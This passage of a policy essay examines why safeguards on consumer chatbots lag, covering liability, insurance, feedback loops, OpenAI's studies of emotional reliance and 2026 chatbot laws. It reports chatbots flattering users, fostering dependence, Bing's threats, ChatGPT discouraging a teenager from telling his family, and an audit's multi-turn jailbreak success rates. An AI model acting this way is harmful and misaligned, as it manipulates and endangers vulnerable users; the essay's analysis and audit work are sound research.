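A company gives less weight to a payment it can delay. Garcia's case reached an agreement to settle 15 months after the first complaint and nearly two years after her son's death. A start-up whose investors expect a return of 20% a year would treat a $10 million payment due in four years as a cost of about $4.8 million today. OpenAI and its rivals can release several new models in that time, so a court may judge a version that nobody uses any more.

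The people who made the decision may also have left. Character.AI's founders returned to Google in August 2024, before Garcia sued, and the chief executive who succeeded them had moved to Disney by the time the company went bankrupt. Individuals can still be sued after they change jobs. Garcia named both founders in her lawsuit, and Florida and Texas want to hold Sam Altman personally liable. If such claims succeed, executives will have more reason to worry about harm that appears years later.

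Many harms are too small to sue over. If bad advice costs a million people $20 each, the total is $20 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine similar claims, though this is harder when a chatbot has given each person a different answer. A pupil whose writing has become slightly worse has an even weaker claim. States can sue on behalf of these people, but an attorney general with limited staff is likely to choose cases that involve death or obvious danger to children.

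### When a company can't pay

Liability also deters less when the damages exceed what the company owns. Suppose a companion app company has assets of $40 million and a 5% chance of doing $400 million of harm. A $5 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected harm by $16 million. But the company can lose at most $40 million, so the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by only $1.6 million. Because that is less than the safeguard costs, the company has a financial incentive to take the risk, even if it is certain to lose every lawsuit.

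Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits probably weren't the main cause. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, but its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media and cited in the same article. The company was therefore losing money even before it paid salaries, office rent or legal costs.

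Character.AI's finances nevertheless show that a popular app may have little money to pay victims. In his complaint, Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman put its audience at more than 20 million monthly users, yet the company reported assets of only $50 million to $100 million when it filed for bankruptcy. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer has offered a little over $32 million for the app, the brand and the models, and that Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court still has to approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

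Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). American bankruptcy law permits such sales under certain conditions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains. They can attract higher bids because the buyer doesn't take on the previous owner's debts. People with older claims generally have to seek payment from the bankrupt company, along with its other creditors. The app can therefore keep running under a new owner while much of the liability for past harm stays with a company that has few assets left.

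In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia tried to make the sale safer by setting nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.AI's platform and its users' data. None appeared in the standard contract that the company published for bidders (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The court had already indicated that it would overrule objections to the rules for the sale, but it could still impose conditions when it approves the sale itself. The company says the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to under-18s and is committed to high safety standards. The first promise is part of the deal, so it should be easier to enforce than the second.

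A wealthier defendant can pay damages that a bankrupt one can't. Google was part of the January settlement, and it can afford damages that would ruin Character.AI. If courts regularly held large suppliers responsible for harm done by small apps, the suppliers would have a stronger reason to check on their customers. But they might also refuse to supply small companies, including careful ones.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

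Another way to deal with companies that can't pay is to require them to buy insurance. In the example above, if the company had to insure itself for the full $400 million and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $20 million without the safeguard and $4 million with it. The $5 million safeguard would then save the company $16 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is effective. If it charged every company the same premium, the company would have even less reason for care than before because the insurer would now pay for the harm, which is another form of moral hazard.

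Insurers have several ways to limit moral hazard. They can inspect a company, require specific precautions, refuse to insure it or make it pay the first part of any claim. They can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

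On this account, insurers have the most to correct when companies can't cover the damage, when competition rewards carelessness or when managers are too optimistic, but they also need the ability and incentive to correct it. Critics cited by Trout point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Competition for market share can reward carelessness in insurers much as it does in the companies they are supposed to discipline.

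Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that hurt people other than the product's users. It has less potential for small risks and for accidents that hurt customers, because customers can punish the maker of a dangerous product by going elsewhere. Trout therefore proposes a narrow insurance requirement for major AI developers, focused on catastrophic risks. The proposal would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer, perhaps a jointly owned one, and would stop a developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safeguards.

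Consumer AI only partly fits this argument. Most of the harm falls on users, which should favour market discipline over insurance, but users can't penalise a company for chatbot flattery that they mistake for honesty. Small companies that make companion apps may also be unable to pay for serious harm, which is one of the main reasons to require insurance. Requiring them to carry it might therefore be more useful than Trout's general conclusion suggests, if insurers could estimate the risk.

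Insurers would find that estimate difficult at present. They normally learn from past claims, but chatbots change every few months and the first important settlements are secret. Courts would also have to be willing to award damages, since an insurer that never expects to pay for a harm has no reason to make its customers prevent it.

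## Feedback loops and the delay in safeguards

Insurers, courts and regulators need evidence of harm before they can do much about it, and while they wait, more people start using the product. Most of the mechanisms described so far either lengthen this delay or make it more harmful. Systems thinking, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another over time, is one way to analyze these mechanisms together.

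### Stocks, flows and feedback

*Thinking in Systems*, by Donella Meadows, starts with stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that can grow or shrink, like the water in a bathtub, and flows fill and drain it. A large stock changes slowly, even after someone turns off the tap. A chatbot's users are a stock, and so are the people who depend on it. If a company prevents all new cases of dependence, the existing cases remain, and their number falls only as people recover or leave.

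A feedback loop exists when the size of a stock affects the flows into or out of it. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction, as when a savings account earns interest on its interest. In a balancing loop, a change sets off something that counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. Balancing loops often fail. Information about the change may arrive too late, go to the wrong place or be hard to interpret, and the action it leads to may be too weak.

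Delay can make a balancing loop oscillate. Meadows gives the example of a car dealer who wants enough cars in stock to cover ten days of sales. When sales rise by 10%, the dealer waits several days to be sure the rise is real (a perception delay), spreads the extra orders over three days (a response delay) and waits five more days for the cars (a delivery delay). Meanwhile the stock keeps falling, so the dealer orders too many cars, then too few, and the stock swings up and down. Reacting faster makes the swings larger, so the dealer can reduce them by reacting more slowly.

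Safeguards involve the same kinds of delay. A company has to notice a harm, decide what to do about it and get the safeguard to its users.

### Two loops that run at different speeds

The reinforcing loop in consumer AI is part of what makes a head start valuable:

More users → more data and revenue → a better product → more users

The balancing loop starts with harm:

More harm → more evidence → stronger safeguards → less harm

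The loops are connected because more users mean more harm if the product stays the same.

A reinforcing loop can level off on its own. Suppose that 1 million extra users pay for improvements that attract another 300,000, who lead to another 90,000, and so on. The total settles at about 1.43 million extra users. If each round attracted more people than the last, growth would continue until something else stopped it, such as a shortage of potential new users.

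The reinforcing loop can run much faster than the balancing one. A company can learn within days whether people return to a new version of its chatbot. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can change AI systems in days, while people's skills, institutions' rules and social norms take weeks, months or years to adapt. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, uses the term "pacing problem" to describe how new products outpace both regulation and rigorous research.

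Companies also get faster feedback about too much caution than about too little. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) argue in *Online Harms AI Audit* that a chatbot that refuses too many requests loses users to one that doesn't, so competition largely corrects the mistake. But a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone, and often nobody but that person hears about the harm.

### What a delay costs

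If a hypothetical chatbot starts with 100 million users and that number doubles every year, it will have 100 × 2^*t* million users after *t* years. Total use by then will be 100 × (2^*t* − 1)/ln 2 million user-years, where a user-year is one person using the chatbot for one year.

| Safeguard arrives after | Unprotected use if users double yearly | Unprotected use if the number of users stays the same |
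|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 million user-years | 50 million user-years |
| 12 months | 144 million user-years | 100 million user-years |
| 18 months | 264 million user-years | 150 million user-years |

If the number of users doubles every year, tripling the delay more than quadruples unprotected use, because many users arrive late in the period. If one user in 1,000 suffered serious harm each year that the safeguard would have prevented, waiting 18 months instead of 6 would mean serious harm to about 204,000 more people. The result does not depend heavily on the growth rate. At 50% growth a year instead of 100%, unprotected use would total 55 million user-years after 6 months and 206 million after 18.

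This is a reason to release an imperfect safeguard early. Suppose a company can release a safeguard that prevents half the harm after 6 months and one that prevents all of it after 18. If it releases both, and each user-year under the first safeguard counts as half an unprotected user-year, the unprotected total falls from 264 million user-years to 162 million.

### Patterns that can lengthen the delay

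Some combinations of loops are so common that systems thinkers have named them. Peter Senge's management book *The Fifth Discipline* describes several, and Daniel Kim summarises them in *System Archetypes at a Glance*.

In escalation, each side responds to a threat from the other and becomes more threatening by doing so. The race to release chatbots can work this way, since a company that speeds up to catch its rival gives the rival a reason to speed up too. Escalation can also be useful. *Thinking in Systems* gives the example of competitors looking for a cure for AIDS. If chatbot companies tried to outdo each other at responding well to distressed users, escalation would shorten the delay in safeguards.

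Shifting the burden means treating a symptom in a way that removes the pressure to fix its cause. A chatbot that recommends a crisis line may attract less criticism, even if it keeps encouraging the user to rely on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to Adam Raine, whose parents later sued OpenAI, but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

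This pattern can do more harm than the early fix prevents. Suppose the half-effective safeguard in the example above relieves so much pressure that the company takes 30 months to finish the full one instead of 18. Unprotected use then comes to 366 million user-years, compared with 264 million if there were no early safeguard. The early safeguard reduces unprotected use only if the full one arrives by about month 25. In practice, it can be hard to say which safeguard is the full one, and Kim acknowledges that the answer often depends on one's perspective.

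Goals can also drift, because people who fall short of a goal can lower it instead of improving their performance, and a gradual decline may go unnoticed. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025, it settled for an earlier version that was also too flattering, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. *Thinking in Systems* recommends keeping standards absolute or basing them on the best past performance, but some of the safety policies described earlier depend on what rivals do.

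### The multipolar trap

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes multipolar traps, in which a competitor can gain an advantage by sacrificing something that all the competitors value. The others then have to do the same or disappear, and once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage. Alexander imagines rats on a crowded island, where those that give up art to spend more time looking for food survive better, until no rat makes art. Consumer AI companies might similarly sacrifice frankness to win return visits.

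Not every missing safeguard results from such a trap. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) lists five conditions for diagnosing one, and two matter most. Making the sacrifice must benefit each company whatever the others do, and everyone must end up worse off than if all had held back. Together, these conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. Adopting a flattering tone may well meet the first condition, because users seem to prefer it. Leaving out crisis referrals probably doesn't, because they cost little to provide and are unlikely to drive many customers away, so a company that omits them can't easily blame its competitors.

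Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish. It suggests that the outcome could change if people were 95% selfish instead. That depends on the payoffs. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a firm that releases early gains 1 point and its rival loses 2, so the firm would hold back only if it cared about its rival's result at least half as much as its own. Caring 5% as much would make no difference. It would be enough if the firm still gained 1 point but others lost more than 20, which is possible when the others include users who get hurt.

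### How long OpenAI took to measure emotional reliance

OpenAI's staff warned about emotional reliance on chatbots in 2020, when they examined Replika. They didn't know how many users depended on their companions, or whether the app made vulnerable users better or worse. Replika could have followed its users over time to find out, but evidence of harm would have counted against serving some of its most devoted customers. OpenAI could have made such research a condition of using its model, but Replika's users were no longer its concern once the two companies stopped working together.

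In 2023, the Bing chatbot's threats and declarations of love started another discussion at OpenAI, this time about how models might manipulate people. OpenAI was already tracking how often people used ChatGPT, down to the hour. It also had the conversations it needed to study whether users were becoming attached, but it did not study this until autumn 2024. The product team needed usage figures to improve ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have needed to measure attachment, which might also have shown that some of the growth was unhealthy.

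In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode that sighed, paused for breath and flirted so much that the company cut the sound. Some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when they finished trying it, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The feature finally led OpenAI's safety researchers to study, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being.

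In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 users and used software to search over 3 million conversations for emotional cues. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. This is a serious problem for a company that chooses between versions by comparing averages in an A/B test, because averages can reveal little about the people most at risk.

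The project also included a month-long trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. After accounting for each person's starting level on each measure, the researchers found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on it and showed more signs of compulsive use.

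The trial does not show that heavy use caused these problems. Participants decided how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. On average, loneliness fell slightly during the month, and so did socialising. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of holidays or the season. Use was also mostly light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, while some people in crisis had spent many hours a day with the chatbot.

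In the published results, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time, though these advantages faded with heavier use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries simplify this when they report that voice mode made no difference. The voices also led people to talk longer, which complicates the comparison. Among heavy users, talking about impersonal topics was associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended conversation was, so a company that looked for dependence only in intimate conversations might miss some of it.

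### From emails to prevalence figures

OpenAI learned about some of the most serious cases from emails. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received messages from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI's misuse team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, material that exploits children, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

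Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters could find individual cases, but only OpenAI could estimate how many there were among all its users. It had little reason to make that estimate before the problem became public, since no law seems to have required it and the result could have helped people who sued the company.

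OpenAI published its first prevalence figures later in 2025, after it had replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5. In a sample of conversations, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

The earlier trial could hardly have detected problems this rare. A random sample of 981 users would have about an even chance of including nobody from the 0.07% group, and on average would include only one or two people from the 0.15% group. Finding such users takes data from a very large number of people, and outside researchers can get that data only if the company cooperates.

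The figures don't measure how much harm ChatGPT did, because possible signs in a conversation are not a diagnosis and some people would have had psychosis or mania without a chatbot. OpenAI counted people who showed signs. Mental health professionals told the reporters that it might be understating the risk, because 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, but that range estimates how many people might be vulnerable, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI took its sample after the change of model, so without a comparable figure for GPT-4o, outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced the problem.

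### When the safeguards arrived

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and updated it in October to help it recognise distress. By the end of November, the company had also added break reminders, searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and alerts for parents. It planned to add age verification in December, but its age check was still unreliable months later.

OpenAI recognised the scale of the problem about five years after the Replika warnings. It received the study's results and the emails of March 2025 a little over two years after ChatGPT's release. The main safeguards followed within about five to nine months, so most of the delay was in recognising the problem. If other companies are similar, they would save more time by looking for harm earlier than by building safeguards faster.

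The safeguards also seem to have worked better for crises than for reliance on chatbots. The MIT lab found that GPT-5 did much better than its predecessor in simulated mental health crises but still had trouble responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

ChatGPT's personality in 2025 swung a little like the car dealer's stock. It became too flattering in spring, and some users found it too cold in August. In mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could again choose a friendlier personality. Two months was a short time to learn whether a slow harm such as dependence had declined. Still, this is a single swing, and competition could explain the return to a friendlier chatbot even if feedback was not delayed.

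### What outsiders found in 2026

By 2026 the main question was whether safeguards worked in the products people used. Anyone with an account could test a chatbot, but few people had a reason to pay for thorough tests whose results would benefit everyone and soon go out of date.

Steel and colleagues, at McGill University in Canada, tested four popular chatbots in June 2026 by trying to get them to produce harmful content over several messages. They succeeded in full in 145 of 420 attempts, or 35%. Where possible, they tested both the app that the public uses and the version that other companies can build on:

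| Product | Version for developers | Public app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

Claude's developer version produced harmful content in 2% of attempts, and its public app was also good at refusing. ChatGPT's app did better than its developer version but often ran a different model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether extra safeguards explained the difference. This shows how hard it is for outsiders to know what they are testing.

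The audit measured resistance to deliberate attempts to get harmful answers, so we can infer little about emotional reliance from its rates. A lonely user may never try to get around a safeguard, and a chatbot that refuses every dangerous request can still flatter people and discourage them from leaving.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to get information from four companion app companies. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi from July to September 2025. The companies' own answers show large gaps in their safeguards. None of the four had a robust age check. Chai and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message, and Chub AI neither checked messages for self-harm nor directed users to help. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

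These answers also show why user complaints are a poor measure of harm. Character.AI confirmed 642 reports about self-harm from users worldwide in those three months, Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi 2. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, so it confirmed at most one report for every 31,000 of them. Chub AI's terms of service did not mention self-harm, so such content could not violate them. A small number of reports can mean that an app is safe, that users don't report problems or that the company doesn't count them.

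After receiving eSafety's notices in October 2025, Character.AI and Nomi made or planned changes to their age checks. Nomi also worked on detecting self-harm material, and Chai worked on redirecting some harmful messages as users sent them. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, which may have protected Australian children but did nothing for children elsewhere. The notices may have caused some of these changes by making the gaps harder to ignore. But Character.AI was also facing lawsuits, and there was no comparison group of companies that hadn't received notices.

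In August 2026, outsiders still had too little information about commercial chatbots, according to JCOTS, which found a lack of independent safety tests and incident reports. Sixteen American states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, despite little evidence of how particular design features affect the whole population. JCOTS still favoured legislation, partly because the long wait for information about social media had delayed action on it.

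### Which links have researchers measured?

The evidence for the two loops is uneven:

| Link | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More users → a better product | Meta used a million examples of user feedback to win more approval | Whether the product became better for users |
| A more appealing product → more use | People who tried a sycophantic version of ChatGPT were more likely to return daily, according to employees | How large the effect was and how long it lasted |
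| More use → more harm | Heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial were lonelier and more dependent | Whether use caused this |
| More harm → more evidence | Emails, news reports, user complaints and OpenAI's prevalence figures | What share of the harm ever becomes visible |
| More evidence → stronger safeguards | OpenAI and the companion app companies made changes after problems came to light | How much was due to the evidence, and how much to lawsuits or publicity |
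| Stronger safeguards → less harm | Newer models and some apps did better in simulated conversations | Whether real users were better off |

The evidence is weakest at the end of the balancing loop. Researchers have measured what chatbots do in tests far better than what happens to people afterwards, so it is mostly an assumption that the new safeguards have reduced emotional reliance.

### What a loop diagram can hide

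A diagram of a reinforcing and a balancing loop can explain almost any outcome, because whether harm rises or falls, we can conclude afterward that the corresponding loop was stronger. *Thinking in Systems* suggests testing a model by asking whether its driving forces are likely to develop as assumed, whether the system would react as the model predicts if they did, and what drives those forces. The exposure calculation above is weak on the last question because it takes growth as given. Safeguards can affect growth, as the complaints about GPT-5 suggest, and so can a scandal.

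If slow feedback explains the delay in safeguards, companies should fix obvious harms much sooner than gradual or private ones. OpenAI began to withdraw its most flattering update within days, after users ridiculed it publicly, but took years to measure emotional attachment. This fits the prediction, though two cases from one company are a weak test. A better test would compare many harms across several companies and record when each harm first appeared, when the company noticed it and when a safeguard arrived.

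Systems thinking can also make it seem that nobody is responsible. *Notes from The Fifth Discipline*, a set of class notes on Senge's book, criticises looking for someone to blame and stresses that people and the causes of their problems belong to one system. This view can be useful when replacing a manager would leave the same incentives in place, but it poorly explains a decision that someone could easily have made differently. For example, OpenAI chose to search conversations for fraud before it searched them for distress. Meta AI and Gemini compete for many of the same users, yet Gemini's app produced harmful content in 67% of the audit's attempts and Meta AI's in 5%.

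Meadows's *Dancing With Systems* includes the maxim "Locate responsibility in the system". For a loop diagram, that could mean labeling each link with whoever controls it. All four companion app companies told eSafety that they considered self-harm material unlawful or harmful, and each decided how its app would respond when a user brought up self-harm. For ChatGPT, OpenAI mostly controlled the link from harm to evidence, because only OpenAI could search all the conversations.

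## Rules and agreements that could change the incentives

A rule that makes OpenAI look for harm earlier may do more good than a larger fine afterwards if only OpenAI can search all of ChatGPT's conversations. Donella Meadows's essay *Leverage Points* (1999) provides a way to compare such remedies by ranking twelve places to intervene in a system. Numbers, such as the size of a fine, are at the weak end. Delays, feedback loops, information flows, rules and goals are progressively stronger.

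Meadows's best example of information changing behavior is an American law of 1986 that required factories to publish their emissions of hazardous chemicals. The law set no limits, but emissions had fallen 40% by 1990, according to the essay, though other causes may have contributed. Meadows admitted that the ranking is a rough guide. A number can matter a great deal once it crosses a threshold, as the penalty did in the first section's prisoner's dilemma.

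### Could AI companies govern themselves?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that manage a shared pasture, fishery or water supply without private ownership or direct state control. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count cows, and the official who fined a rule-breaker kept half the fine.

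Ostrom found eight conditions that long-lasting groups tended to meet. The large AI companies meet only some of them:

| Condition | Large AI companies |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A few developers dominate, but hundreds of small apps are outside any group they might form |
| Rules that suit the circumstances | Possible, since the companies know their products well |
| Members can change the rules | Yes, in a voluntary agreement |
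| Monitoring | Weak, because outsiders can't see most tests or conversations |
| Penalties that grow with repeated violations | None |
| A cheap way to settle disputes | None |
| Authorities let the group make its own rules | Partly, within competition law |
| Small groups nested in larger ones | Partly, since apps must accept their model supplier's terms |

The companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes it easier to respond when one of them breaks a promise. But the table leaves out that a villager who overgrazed the pasture hurt the village's own cows, while AI companies mainly share a reputation. A chatbot that slowly makes teenagers lonelier may hardly damage that reputation, so an industry group that met all eight conditions could prevent scandals and still neglect gradual harm.

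Voluntary promises have a mixed record at best. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, arguing for legislation in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), says companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. JCOTS concludes that voluntary commitments by social media companies did little to reduce harm.

Some narrower agreements could still help. Companies could share the cost of a test for how chatbots treat distressed users, and discourage free riding by certifying only those that help pay for the test and take it. They could also report incidents to a common body, though each would worry that its reports might end up in a lawsuit. American aviation partly addresses this worry by letting pilots report mistakes to NASA in confidence, after which the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation.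 A similar system would help chatbot developers learn from each other's failures, but confidential reports would do little for a family looking for evidence.

Age checks suit a common standard because a strict company may lose users to a lax one. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires apps to request a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. Rival apps on the same phone therefore start from the same information.

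Competition law permits many joint tests and technical standards, but an agreement between rivals to delay their products is legally much riskier. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineers' rule against competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would endanger the public. AI companies that agreed to delay their products for six months of testing could face a similar objection. Strict rules are justified because rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after they and Daimler agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A government can avoid the problem by requiring the delay itself.

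### What the law requires in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet "a user's social needs", but excludes products such as customer service bots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that this definition makes it unclear whether some general-purpose products are covered. JCOTS thinks distinguishing companions from other chatbots isn't meaningful for policy, since people use both for companionship.

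| Law | Main duties | From | Maximum penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis referrals for all users. Break reminders every three hours for known minors | January 2026 | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for their actual damages if higher |
| California SB 1119 | Risk assessment before release. Time limits and other protections for under-18s | Mostly July 2027 | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional |
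| New York, Article 47 | Crisis referrals. A reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human | November 2025 | Penalties sought by the attorney general |
| New York, Article 48 | No flattery, simulated emotion or other "unsafe" features for under-18s | January 2027 | $25,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act | No manipulation that causes significant harm. A notice that the user is dealing with AI | February 2025 (manipulation), August 2026 (notice) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (manipulation), €15 million or 3% (notice) |
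| Australian industry codes | Age checks, and protection of children from sexual and self-harm content | March 2026 | A$49.5 million |

The most common duty, telling users that they are talking to AI, probably has little effect on sycophancy. In the *Science* experiments described earlier, flattery influenced people about as much when they knew it came from an AI. Crisis referrals address a more serious danger, but nobody can yet say how many people these laws have helped. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report annually how many referrals they made. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because chatbots have become better at detecting it.

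### California's default settings

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to reduce the risks it finds. This directly addresses the race to release, because a rival can't legally skip the assessment to gain a head start in California. But the company does the assessment itself and doesn't need anyone's approval.

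For children, the chatbot must by default limit a session to one hour and total use to two hours a day, send no push notifications and keep no memory of past conversations for later use. There are some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romance, discouraging breaks or flattering a child excessively.

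These defaults affect companies' incentives as well as harm to children. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Switching off notifications blocks that method for children. Switching off memory makes it easier to move to another chatbot, so companies gain less from getting children started early.

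The penalties could be large enough to deter violations. Suppose a company earns an extra $20 a year from each child by ignoring the time limits. A $5,000 penalty per child outweighs that gain if the chance of paying it is above 0.4%. Local prosecutors also have a reason to bring cases because their offices keep the penalties they win, rather like the official in Törbel.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. The law's text is weaker, in that a company faced with a credible and imminent threat can either notify a parent with a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

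SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, apparently from January 2027, when new California laws normally take effect, but the replacement duties don't start until July 2027. Read literally, the bill leaves six months without the break reminders or the rule against sexual images for minors, although other laws still apply.

The other gap is in the independent audits, which large companies must have by 2029. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's peak revenue was far below that, and so was the projected 2025 revenue of all companion apps combined. So the audits will cover OpenAI, Google and Meta but probably miss almost every specialised companion app. A threshold based on the number of young users would cover more of them.

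### New York's list and the rules abroad

New York's earlier companion law, Article 47, applies to users of all ages. WSHU (2025) reports that the state will spend the fines on suicide prevention. Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans twelve features for minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a chatbot from claiming a personal relationship with a child, asking unprompted questions about the child's emotions or using personal information the child gave it in an earlier session. A court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them, which could cost more than the fine.

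The ban on flattery is a rare law that targets sycophancy directly, but the statute doesn't define it. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company probably shouldn't have to pay $25,000 because its tutoring chatbot tells a pupil "good question", but arguably should if the chatbot praises every weak essay. Companies will have to guess where a court would draw the line.

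The EU's AI Act relies on broader rules. Its ban on harmful manipulation covers techniques that exploit a person's age or disability, but enforcing it requires showing that the system materially distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. This is hard to show for a companion app that slightly increases loneliness. The Act also sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include some uses in education but not most companion apps. Those duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

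Australia gave eSafety stronger powers. The regulator can enforce the codes and compel companies to answer questions, as it did with the four companion apps in the previous section. Compelling answers changes the flow of information, which is on Meadows's list, and companies began to close some gaps within months.

### Bills in Congress and the states' freedom to act

No federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote on 30 November. Congress has several bills to choose from:

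- The Kids Online Safety Act would impose a duty of care on online platforms. A Senate committee advanced it on 5 August with three other bills, reports Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.
- The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot advertising to minors and limit manipulative design. The committee removed users' right to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).
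- The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and make every chatbot verify users' ages. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in the spring, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026).
- The House passed its own package in June, but it differs from the Senate's versions, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

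The main dispute is over whether a federal law should override state laws, which is called pre-emption. In June the White House was offering to support child safety bills in exchange for pre-emption of some state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A House draft proposed three years of pre-emption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

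A single national rule would spare companies from following dozens of different ones and could bind all competitors at once. But if Congress overrode state laws without passing an equally strong rule, it would delay safeguards further. It would also prevent a useful comparison that will soon be possible, between California's time limits and New York's feature bans.

Pre-emption already affects whom the states protect. A White House order discouraged state AI laws but exempted "child safety protections", and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for this reason. JCOTS also found documented emotional harm among adults, but most of the new protections don't cover them.

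### Proposals that go further

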